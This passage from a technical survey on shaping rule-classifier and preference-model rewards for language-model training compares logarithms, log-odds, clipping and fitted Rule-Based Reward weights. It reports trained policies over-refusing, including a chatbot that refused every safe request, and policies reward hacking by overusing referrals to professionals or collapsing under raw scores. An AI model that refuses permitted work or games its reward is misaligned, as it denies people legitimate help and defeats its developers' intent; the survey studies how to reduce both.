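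The logarithm also leaves reply C at about a third, even though the policy is conditioned on compliance, because the classifier is unsure about C. Conditioning keeps the replies the starting policy would give on the occasions when the verdict was "complies", and a reply that passes half the time turns up on many of them. If the classifier were certain about every reply, the conditioned policy would never break the rule. A developer who wants doubtful replies to become rare has to go beyond conditioning, usually by lowering γ. The weight on each reply is then *q* to the power 1/γ. With Sparrow's γ of 0.2, that is the fifth power, and reply C falls to about 4%.

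Lowering γ strengthens the penalty from the plain probability too, but the logarithm also separates replies that are all likely to be violations. At γ = 0.145, a reward of *q* makes a reply that certainly violates the rule a thousand times less likely relative to one that complies. But it favours a reply with a *q* of 0.02 over one with a *q* of 0.001 by a factor of only 1.14, relative to their starting probabilities. With the logarithm at γ = 1, the factor is 20.

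The argument also depends on a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. For a single rule, the same reply maximizes *q*, log *q* and the log-odds, so all three lead to the same optimum. Many training methods now drop the penalty. In those methods, the conversion still affects the size of the training steps and the path training takes, but Bayes' rule no longer gives a reason to prefer the logarithm.

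Even with a penalty, the match may be loose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which also interprets the reward as a log-likelihood, cautions that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing training settings. It helps a developer understand what policy a reward of log *q* should produce in theory, but whether the algorithm produces that policy is an empirical question.

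### The log-sigmoid for classifiers and preference models

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning to derive a reward. Their goal is to sample replies that are "good" in some respect, so they define the target policy as the starting policy multiplied by P(good)^(1/γ). Comparing this with the formula for π* shows that the reward must be log P(good).

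A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels produces a raw score *s* on the log-odds scale, and the sigmoid function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) turns it into a probability. The right reward is log σ(*s*), which for a rule classifier is log *q*. Passing the raw score *s* to the training algorithm would mean using the log-odds as the reward.

They illustrate the difference with two replies whose probabilities of being good are 0.99 and 0.999. The odds are 99 and 999, so at γ = 1 the log-odds favour the second reply by a factor of about 10, relative to the starting policy. The logarithm favours it by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between two replies that good, and the classifier probably can't measure it reliably. Lowering the penalty to γ = 0.1 increases the factors to about 11 billion for the log-odds and 1.09 for the logarithm.

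Preference reward models need an extra step. They learn from comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one reply beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Only differences mean anything, since adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. A nonlinear function such as log σ would nevertheless give different results after the shift. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reply good if it would beat a chosen reference reply to the same prompt, which gives the reward

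$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(s(x,y) - s_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This reward rises almost one for one with *s* when *s* is well below the reference score, and flattens out towards zero when *s* is above it. For harmlessness, the reference can be the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal would score too low to be a useful reference for helpfulness, so the reference there was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 replies from the starting model.

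### Adding logarithms over several rules

With several rules, a developer may want the probability that a reply obeys all of them. If the judgements are independent, this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(\text{all rules hold}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

Wang and colleagues compare two replies scored on two properties. The first has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and the second has 0.45 and 0.99. The sum of the log-odds is the same for both, because the odds multiply to 81 in each case (9 × 9 and (0.45/0.55) × 99). The second reply's near-certainty on one property makes up for probably failing on the other. The sum of logarithms favours the first reply, because its probabilities multiply to 0.81, which is 1.8 times the second reply's 0.4455.

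The example counts against log-odds, but it doesn't favor the logarithm over a plain average of the probabilities, which is also higher for the first reply (0.90 against 0.72). The average and the sum of logarithms can rank replies differently in other cases. If one reply has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 and another has 0.99 and 0.25, the second has a slightly higher average (0.62 against 0.60), but the first has a higher product (0.36 against 0.25) and therefore a higher sum of logarithms.

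A sum also avoids the dilution that comes with averaging. Reply D scores about 3 units below reply A whether the list has one rule or 23, as long as they do equally well on the other rules. Sparrow's geometric mean averages the logarithms, so each additional rule reduces the weight of the others. But in a sum, small doubts add up. A clean reply with a *q* of 0.98 on each of 23 rules gets a joint probability of 0.63, as if it had a 37% chance of breaking at least one rule.

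The independence assumption requires only that, for a given prompt and reply, knowing the verdict on one rule doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Hateful replies can still be insulting more often than other replies are. But overlapping rules can violate the assumption. Suppose a borderline joke has a *q* of 0.5 on each of the rules against hate, insults and stereotypes, and raters who object to it always object on all three grounds. The true probability that it passes all three is 0.5, but the product is 0.125, so the penalty triples from 0.69 to 2.08. As with an average, merging near-duplicate rules first would help.

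The plain sum gives every rule the same importance. Multiplying a rule's logarithm by a weight *w* replaces *q* with *q* to the power *w*, so the total is no longer the log-probability that all the rules hold. For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave the sum unweighted and adjust the reference scores instead. Lowering the reference score for one property makes its reward flatten out sooner, which shifts training towards the other property. This method can't be applied directly to a rule classifier, which has no reference score.

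### Experiments with the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which contain about 44,000 and 42,000 examples respectively. They used half of each set to train 220-million-parameter reward models and the other half to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and they repeated the runs with many values of γ to compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model.

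Two models not used in training evaluated the results. One was a larger reward model, which counted a reply as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's replies on helpfulness, or the 95th on harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model that compared pairs of replies in both orders. Training with the log-sigmoid gave better results than training with the raw score at every level of drift, under both evaluations.

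For the combined goal, a win meant beating the starting model's median on both properties. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weights the researchers tried. The sum of log-sigmoids again outperformed the baseline, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled replies. It also did better when the policy had barely moved, too early for much reward hacking, so they attribute that part of the gain to the "all properties hold" effect.

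In a finding directly relevant to the medical rule, they report that policies trained on the raw harmlessness score often resorted to telling people to consult a doctor, psychologist or lawyer, and that the log-sigmoid greatly reduced this. The log-odds column in the table of four replies shows the same tendency toward referrals, with the bare referral rising from 10% to 70%.

These experiments used preference models and compared log σ(*s*) with the raw score, which corresponds to comparing log *q* with the log-odds. They did not test the plain probability. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did test it in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, where they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on several versions of one preference score. Their preferred reward, σ(*s* − *s*_ref), is the probability that a reply beats a reference reply, so it corresponds to *q*. The table shows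 results after one pass through the training prompts. The win rate is against the starting model and corrects for judges' preference for long replies.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Whitened score | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
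| Score rescaled to its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse seen with the raw score, but on the first benchmark the model trained with it ended slightly below its starting point, while the one trained with the sigmoid finished far ahead. Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded. The PPO algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. They argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic, and that these errors then carry over into the advantages. Consistent with this, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic and compares replies to the same prompt.

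The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm, however. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile of the reference scores as its midpoint, while the sigmoid was averaged over ten reference replies. Every method also used the same KL weight, 0.005, whereas Wang and colleagues used values from about 0.014 to 0.29 for the log-sigmoid and compared policies at equal drift. The sigmoid mainly kept performance high for longer, and Fu and colleagues report that it did little to raise the best result reached during a run.

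The writing experiment by Fan and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the average probability beat the average of unclipped log-odds. It was also closer to rule checking, because a judge scored separate criteria. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for limiting the reward, but they don't show whether log *q* from a yes-or-no rule classifier would do better or worse than *q* at the same amount of drift.

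### The case for log-odds

Researchers used log-odds in language-model training before they used the log-sigmoid. In a controlled test of their method, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used its log-odds of "positive" as the reward for a language model that continued passages from books. They describe the log-odds as the input to the classifier's final sigmoid.

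The log-odds are appealing partly because the classifier computes them before the probability, so they keep distinctions that a rounded probability may lose. For a classifier that answers "Yes" or "No", they are the difference between the two logits. If *q* rounds to exactly 1 for two clearly compliant replies, both get the same reward, even though their log-odds might be 8 and 12. A policy that already obeys a rule on nearly every reply could still learn from such differences, if they are meaningful.

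Log-odds also have a probabilistic interpretation. By Bayes' rule, *q*/(1 − *q*) is proportional to a reply's frequency among the starting policy's compliant replies divided by its frequency among that policy's violations. Training on log-odds at γ = 1 therefore favours replies that are much more typical of compliance than of violation. This may suit a developer who wants a wide safety margin, but it also explains why bland, unmistakably safe replies score so well.

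The best-known use is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models. Meta's researchers trained two preference models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, because a single model struggled with both. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the combined score chooses between them:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

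*R*_s and *R*_h are the safety and helpfulness scores after a sigmoid, so both lie between 0 and 1. Only the safety score counts on prompts that the researchers had tagged as likely to draw unsafe replies. On other prompts, the helpfulness score counts unless the safety score is below 0.15, the threshold for flagging a reply as unsafe. On a test set, 89% of the replies that the safety model flagged at this threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. So many unsafe replies to untagged prompts would still receive their helpfulness score.

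The algorithm then converts the combined score to log-odds, which undoes the earlier sigmoid and recovers each model's original linear output, and whitens the result. *Llama 2* reports that this made training more stable and balanced the reward properly against the KL penalty. The stated reason is practical and concerns scale, so it is unrelated to the argument from Bayes' rule.

Switching between two scores makes the reward jump at the threshold. For an untagged prompt, a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets log-odds of 2.2 if its safety score is 0.16, but −1.8 if its safety score is 0.14. A developer may want a strong penalty at the threshold, but the formula can also give a useless reply a higher reward for being slightly less safe. A reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but −1.8 if its safety score is 0.14.

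Llama 2's success is weak evidence for using the log-odds. In the first four of five rounds, Meta used only rejection sampling, which generates several replies, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to imitate it. Any increasing conversion picks the same reply, so using *R*_c would have given the same results in those rounds. Only the later PPO stage depended on the log-odds. It used a KL weight of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and ran for 200 to 400 iterations, with tests on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Fu and colleagues' whitened score, which is close to Meta's conversion, collapsed at the same KL weight of 0.005, but their model was much smaller and they fixed the training length in advance. Early stopping and Meta's repeated collection of fresh preference data may have prevented a similar collapse in Llama 2.

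### The cost of having no limit

The logarithm has no lower limit, and log-odds have no limit in either direction, so a single bad judgement can distort the reward much more than it would in an average. If the classifier wrongly gives a harmless reply a *q* of 0.0001 on one rule, the reply loses 9.2 from a sum of logarithms, against about 0.04 from an average over 23 rules. With log-odds, a violation that the classifier mistakes for an unusually safe reply can also earn a reward of 9 or more. How often such errors happen depends on how well the classifier's extreme probabilities match actual rates of compliance.

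Developers usually respond by clipping *q*, which means setting a floor and perhaps a ceiling. Restricting *q* to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 limits the logarithm to between −4.6 and −0.01, and the log-odds to between −4.6 and 4.6. In the formula for the best policy with γ = 1, this floor cuts the probability of a certain violation, relative to that of a certainly compliant reply, to about one hundredth of its starting value. If 20% of the starting policy's replies were clear violations and the rest clearly complied, the best policy would still break the rule about 0.25% of the time. A lower floor would reduce this figure but increase the penalty on compliant replies that the classifier mistakes for clear violations.

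Clipping has produced mixed results. Fan and colleagues got their best result from clipped log-odds. Fu and colleagues got one of their worst from a score clipped around its running mean, although a fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce reward hacking. Clipping around a running mean may work less well because the mean rises as the policy finds higher-scoring replies, and the ceiling rises with it, so the policy can keep pursuing higher scores.

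A steep penalty also has no direct effect on a reply that the policy never produces. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a very small model that completes "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which leaves so few possible completions that the total probability of offensive ones can be calculated exactly. The reward was the raw score of a toxicity classifier. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the probability of offensive completions fell quickly at first and then almost stopped falling, because such completions had become too rare to appear in training.

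Their remedy is to train a second model to find low-reward replies that the policy might still give, then lower the probability of those replies directly. In the toy test, this made offensive completions much less likely without reducing average reward. They also tested it on models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters and compared it with baselines that included a reward whose penalty grew exponentially as scores fell. When the aim was a very low rate of bad replies, the second model gave a better trade-off between that rate and average performance, even though the policy received half as many updates. The models were small and their replies at most 100 tokens long. Still, when violations are already rare, finding more of them to train on may help more than using a steeper conversion.

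## Fitting weights so that the total reward ranks replies correctly

Averages, logarithms and log-odds each fix the shape of the penalty in advance, but the developer still has to choose how much weight to give the rules relative to the preference score. Mu and colleagues instead specify which replies should rank above which, then fit weights so that the total reward, including the preference score, ranks them in that order. They call the fitted term a Rule-Based Reward.

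### Propositions and classes

They built it for a chatbot whose preference reward model had learned only from helpfulness comparisons, none of which involved unsafe requests. The rules covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone talks about self-harm, acknowledges the person's feelings before declining to give methods. The model should comply with safe requests, even those that involve a dangerous subject, such as classifying a hateful text.

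Mu and colleagues split the rules into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language", because they found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they grade a reply against a long policy. Whether a proposition is good or bad depends on the request. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not. The grader was a model trained only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content with higher precision. They computed each proposition's probability from the grader's "yes" and "no" logits.

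The reward also uses the probabilities of five classes of reply: ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable but logical, illogical, and containing disallowed content. To get the probability of a class, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then divide by the sum of these products over all the classes. A simplified version for hard refusals has three classes and three propositions, and the grader might give a reply probabilities of 0.9 for "refuses", 0.3 for "judgmental" and 0.1 for "complies".

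| Class | Definition | Product | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses, not judgmental, does not comply | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567 | 0.62 |
| Less good | Refuses, judgmental, does not comply | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243 | 0.27 |
| Unacceptable | Complies | 0.100 | 0.11 |

The products add up to only 0.91 because a reply that neither refuses nor complies belongs to none of the three classes.

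Class probabilities let a weighted sum reward combinations of propositions. If the sum used only separate propositions, an apology would earn the same credit whether or not the reply went on to refuse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports this kind of grouping, since requiring every criterion in a group to hold recovered part of the quality lost by using a plain checklist total.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the propositions as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose refusing and complying are exact opposites, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that the reply refuses and does not comply is then 0.9, but the product gives 0.81. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of the dependencies among criteria to adjust each criterion's score before adding the scores up. The error matters less in a Rule-Based Reward, where the class probabilities are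 only inputs to a fit, so a larger weight can make up for a class whose probability is always too low.

### The total reward and the hinge loss

The features φ are the proposition and class probabilities, 20 of them for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these to the preference score *s*:

$$R(x,y) = s(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

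The preference model stays as it is, and only the weights *w* change. For every pair of replies to the same prompt in which *y*_a should rank above *y*_b, the hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

and the fit minimises its average over all such pairs. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1.

Suppose a user asks for forbidden content. The preference model, which was not trained to penalise such content, scores a reply containing it at 2.0 and an ideal refusal at 0.5. Without the rule term, the loss for this pair is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. To bring the loss to zero, the rule term must favour the refusal by at least 2.5, which is the 1.5 difference between the preference model's scores plus the margin of 1.

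How large the weights must be depends on how far apart the grader's probabilities are. If the only feature were "contains disallowed content", with 0.95 for the forbidden reply and 0.05 for the refusal, a weight of about −2.8 would be enough. If the grader gave 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the weight would have to be −25. The fit thus corrects for a narrow range much as whitening does, and it similarly amplifies random errors. With a weight of −25, an error of 0.05 in the probability would change the reward by 1.25.

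Pairs already ranked correctly by the required margin add nothing to the loss, so they don't push the weights any higher. Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and set it as high as they could without raising the error rate on held-out data. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, explains that the rule term should enforce the safety preferences and otherwise affect the total as little as possible, so that the preference model can still guide things like writing style.

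How often the trained policy breaks a rule depends on the KL weight γ as well as the margin. Under the formula for the best policy, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better reply by *e* to the power 1/γ, which is 2.7 at a KL weight of 1 and 148 at Sparrow's weight of 0.2.

### Synthetic replies and a test before training

The researchers fitted the weights on a separate set of replies from the 518 hand-labelled ones used to tune the grader's prompts. They selected about 6,700 prompts with an automated moderation model and had a language model write four replies to each. A prompt that called for a hard refusal got one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one reply with the disallowed content. The written rules determined the order, so nobody had to rank the roughly 27,000 replies by hand. If the two faulty refusals tie, each prompt supplies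 five ordered pairs.

With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. A developer can test the reward on held-out synthetic replies before starting reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues counted how often a flawed reply outscored the ideal one. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the preference model alone did not separate ideal refusals, faulty refusals and forbidden content. Adding the fitted term separated the three and ranked them correctly.

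They repeated the test with graders of four sizes. The smallest used about 0.001% of the largest one's training compute.

| Grader | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors: hard refusal | Ranking errors: soft refusal | Ranking errors: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
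| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The weaker graders erred mostly on safe requests, and the trained policies showed the same pattern. Over-refusal declined as the grader grew, while safety stayed about constant. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest and largest graders but worse with the middle sizes. Mu and colleagues think that small graders mainly encouraged refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well but did so too often.

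### Results against human safety data

The main experiment compared three models similar in size to GPT-4. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second also used safety comparisons from experienced human annotators, and the third used the Rule-Based Reward. Members of the research team rated replies without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

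| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The Rule-Based Reward gave the best balance, though the human data gave the safest model. The model trained with the Rule-Based Reward was only slightly safer than the helpfulness-only model, at 97.3% against 93.6%. The percentages and standard errors are consistent with about 330 replies per model, so the difference is about a dozen replies. Only 70 of the prompts in the human evaluation called for a hard refusal. The gain was clearer on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations. The moderation model classified 73.7% of the helpfulness-only model's replies as safe, compared with 95.9% with the Rule-Based Reward and 99.0% with human data.

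The third model also received supervised training on the ideal synthetic replies before reinforcement learning, so these results don't isolate the effect of the fitted reward. Tests on a smaller policy separate the two effects. After the supervised stage, 56% of its hard refusals had the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness score reduced that share to zero, while adding the Rule-Based Reward raised it to 77%. Without the supervised stage, the share still reached 62% with the Rule-Based Reward, but over-refusal was somewhat higher.

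### The reward model that taught a chatbot to refuse everything

The human-data model in the table was a second attempt. The first got a perfect safety score because it refused too much, including every safe request in the evaluation set.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons used to train the preference reward model. Annotators had sampled four replies per prompt from a language model and rated them. Their instructions asked for variety but did not say how many safe prompts should include a bad refusal, and only a third did. Refusals therefore appeared in the safety data as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though the safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed this by replacing one non-ideal reply to each safe prompt with a refusal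 from a list of about 50, then training again.

The researchers explain this by saying that instructions can get lost when people turn them into comparisons and a reward model has to infer them back. A Rule-Based Reward skips that step. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the rule term penalises it directly. This seems right, but the method does not fully solve the problem of balance, because the weights also come from comparisons and the policy's behaviour still depends on the mix of prompts. When the researchers raised the proportion of prompts that called for a hard refusal, the policy became safer but also refused more safe requests.

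### Fitted against hand-set weights

Fitting weights is worthwhile only if they work better than weights a developer sets by hand. Mu and colleagues tried hand-set weights of 1 for ideal replies, 1/3 for acceptable replies with imperfect style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical replies, and −1 for replies with disallowed content. In another run, they multiplied these weights by 10.

In the example above, the smaller weights would give the ideal refusal an advantage of at most 2, enough to overcome its preference-score deficit of 1.5 but not to reach the full margin. The larger weights would give it an advantage of up to 20, so the preference score would hardly matter.

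Two column headings in the appendix results table appear to be swapped. As printed, the table shows the model trained on human safety data giving unsafe replies a quarter of the time and almost never over-refusing, the reverse of the main results. According to the text, adding the rule term to this model cut over-refusal by 16 points, which matches the table only if the headings are exchanged. Two rows for models trained on outdated safety data match the text only as printed, so the mistake does not affect the whole table. With the headings exchanged, the medium-sized policies scored as follows.

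| Reward for safety | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 89.9 | 0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |

Fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals, while hand-set weights led to safer replies. The differences in F1 are about 1 point, with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 on each score, so they could easily be chance. The fitted weights did better on style, and that difference is real, at least against the smaller hand-set weights. Some of this advantage may come from extra features, because the fitted reward could use the individual propositions, while the hand-set weights applied only to the five classes and were the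 same for every response type.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, likewise found little benefit from more elaborate weights. It compared one hand-set list of weights for all tasks with weights that a judge model generated for each task. On three models, the hand-set list was safer by 0.1 to 3.0 points and about as useful. However, the judge's weights were not fitted to ranked replies, so the result is stronger evidence that a sensible hand-set list works well than that fitting works poorly.

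OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had used Rule-Based Rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to use them in later models.

### Which errors a linear fit can correct

Mu and colleagues criticise Sparrow for lacking a step that makes sure the final reward ranks replies correctly. Such a step may make imperfect probabilities good enough, though they don't say so explicitly. The hinge loss measures only whether the total reward ranks replies correctly, not whether a probability of 0.8 means an 80% chance.

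Their two smallest graders suggest that fitted weights can rank replies well even when a grader's verdicts on one proposition are useless. When judging whether a reply stated an inability to comply, the smallest grader was right only 5.6% of the time, and the next size up was right 94.4% of the time. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always "no", whatever the reply. Yet the rewards fitted to these graders put a flawed reply above an ideal hard refusal only 5.2% and 0.9% of the time, respectively. The probabilities behind a constant "yes" may still be slightly higher when "yes" is correct, and a large weight can amplify that difference. Much of the ranking accuracy may also have come from other propositions.

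A weight can scale or reverse a feature, but it can't change the relative spacing of the feature's values. Suppose three replies have true chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of containing disallowed content, and an overconfident grader gives them 0.02, 0.90 and 0.98. The true chances are evenly spaced, but the grader's scores rise by 0.88 and then by 0.08, so with any negative weight the penalty increases eleven times as much in the first step as in the second. If the preference model scores the worst reply 1 point above the middle one, the weight must be −25 to put the middle reply 1 point ahead. The rule term then places the middle reply 22 points below the safest one, and the policy learns to avoid anything that looks at all suspicious.

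Such bends are probably common, since more than half of the judge probabilities that Fan and colleagues examined were close to 0 or 1. Mu and colleagues allow any numerical feature and a nonlinear model in place of the weighted sum, so a developer could add log *q* as a feature or recalibrate the probabilities first. All their experiments used the weighted sum. The class probabilities help with combinations of propositions, but the way they are constructed does not straighten the curve for a single proposition.

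The synthetic replies are a more serious weakness. They are ideal, faulty in a chosen way or plainly forbidden, so they provide little evidence about borderline cases, where an overconfident grader does the most harm. The researchers also used the Rule-Based Reward's own graders, along with other filters, to check that each reply had its intended traits, and generated a new one if it didn't. If a grader misses one forbidden reply in ten, those replies are the most likely to fail the check and be replaced. The fitting data would then leave out the grader's worst mistakes, and so would the held-out test if its replies went through the same filter. Error rates of 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore understate the errors on the policy's own replies, especially as training moves the policy away from the fitting data.

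*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) avoids part of this problem for coding agents. It chooses the weights that best rank recorded attempts at a task by their actual outcomes. It also perturbs the judge's scores during the fit so that the weights don't depend on small errors in judging. The method requires a reliable measure of the outcome, which programming tasks often provide, but no comparable measure exists for a refusal to a person in distress.

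### Later ways of setting the weights

Many later systems do not fit the weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) either gives every criterion in a checklist a weight and adds up the weighted verdicts, or passes the whole list to a judge model and asks for one overall score. Under equal weights, several minor points of style can outweigh a factual error, so *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) estimates each criterion's importance from the prompt and the criteria alone.

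A weight has to account for more than a criterion's importance, as a test by Fan and colleagues shows. Their benchmark defines the correct ranking with a weight of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Applying the same weights to a judge's scores gave worse results than equal weights in four of ten settings and the same results in two. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, which is how strongly the judge's score responds to it. If the judge barely responds to an important criterion, tripling the weight may still leave that criterion with too little influence, and it also triples the noise that the score adds to the total.

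The same researchers also trained a small neural network with Mu and colleagues' hinge loss. The network takes the judge's scores for a prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The learned weights improved the rankings in nine of ten settings, usually only slightly. With averaged probabilities, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly rose from 74.5% to 75.1% with one judge and from 81.4% to 82.0% with another. The largest gain, from 56.8% to 62.0%, came when the scores were pass-or-fail verdicts. Fan and colleagues warn that learned weights need labelled data and overfit easily.

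ENCORE, which gives less weight to rules with high-entropy ratings, needs no labels to set its weights. With *H* standing for the entropy of a rule's ratings over the whole dataset, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, give rule *k* the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with τ set to 2 by default. A very large τ would make the weights equal, and a very small one would leave only the rules with the lowest entropy.

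In their main test, ENCORE also beat a neural network trained to choose the weights, by 2.5 points. Its lead over equal weights comes almost entirely from one of five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other four changed by 2 points or less. Li and colleagues wrongly list Rule-Based Rewards among the methods with uniform weights, and they did not test weights fitted with Mu and colleagues' method.

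Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why weighting rules by entropy works. If a rule's ratings don't favour the better reply, training the weights on human preferences will leave that rule's weight near zero. This is true, but the proof assumes that a rule with maximum entropy gives random ratings, which need not be true. A rule whose ratings spread evenly over ten levels has maximum entropy, yet it could rank every reply perfectly. A rule that gives every reply the same rating has zero entropy and provides no information, but the formula would give it about three times the weight of the rule with evenly spread ratings. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely from a capable judge, but nearly constant ratings seem quite likely for a rule against threats, which few replies break.

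Several newer methods favour criteria whose scores vary. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that separate the current replies to a prompt, and less to those that largely repeat one another. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight during training towards the kinds of criteria that the policy still fails, within limits meant to preserve the original priorities. Both make sense for reinforcement learning, because a criterion that gives every reply the same score contributes nothing to the advantage. They don't directly contradict ENCORE, because they measure variation within a prompt or failures by the current policy, while ENCORE measures spread across a dataset. But a criterion's scores can also vary because the judge is guessing, and labels are needed to distinguish this from real differences between replies.

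Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, question whether fixed weights are suitable. They treat each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good replies from bad. A reply's reward is the level of quality that best explains its verdicts. They prove that when two criteria differ in these respects, no fixed set of weights is the most informative at every level of quality. This result depends on their assumption that the chance of passing a criterion rises with quality along a cumulative normal curve. With the very similar logistic curve, weights proportional to each criterion's sharpness are the most informative at every level.

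The method beat an ordinary weighted sum by 1.7 points when each was used to train a 4-billion-parameter model, with one run of each. It assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. That may hold for the parts of a good scientific answer, but it fits a list of prohibitions poorly, since a reply that makes no threats may still break another rule by naming a painkiller and a daily dose.

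## Turning the probability into a verdict, a multiplier or a constraint

A developer can also round the probability to a verdict of 1 or 0. The judges that Fan and colleagues tested were usually so confident that this would change little. Rounding also stops rewarding the policy for improving the score of a reply that already passes. Raising *q* from 0.98 to 0.9999 adds 5.3 to the log-odds but leaves the verdict at 1. The drawback is that a reply near the threshold, like C, gains a full unit by moving from 0.49 to 0.51.

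### Zero or one for each rule

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, built a reward from such verdicts. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 256 pairs of replies and had it explain why one reply in each pair was better. The model then turned its reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original list. During training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge decides whether a reply satisfies each of the *K* rules, and the rule reward is the share it satisfies:

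$$r_{\text{rules}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i(x,y), \qquad v_i \in \{0,1\}$$

The total reward also includes the score of a preference reward model. Wang and Xiong argue that a judge makes fewer mistakes when it only has to decide whether a rule holds, so the policy has fewer mistakes to exploit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and compared it with models trained on the preference score alone.

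| Training | Win rate against the starting model | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
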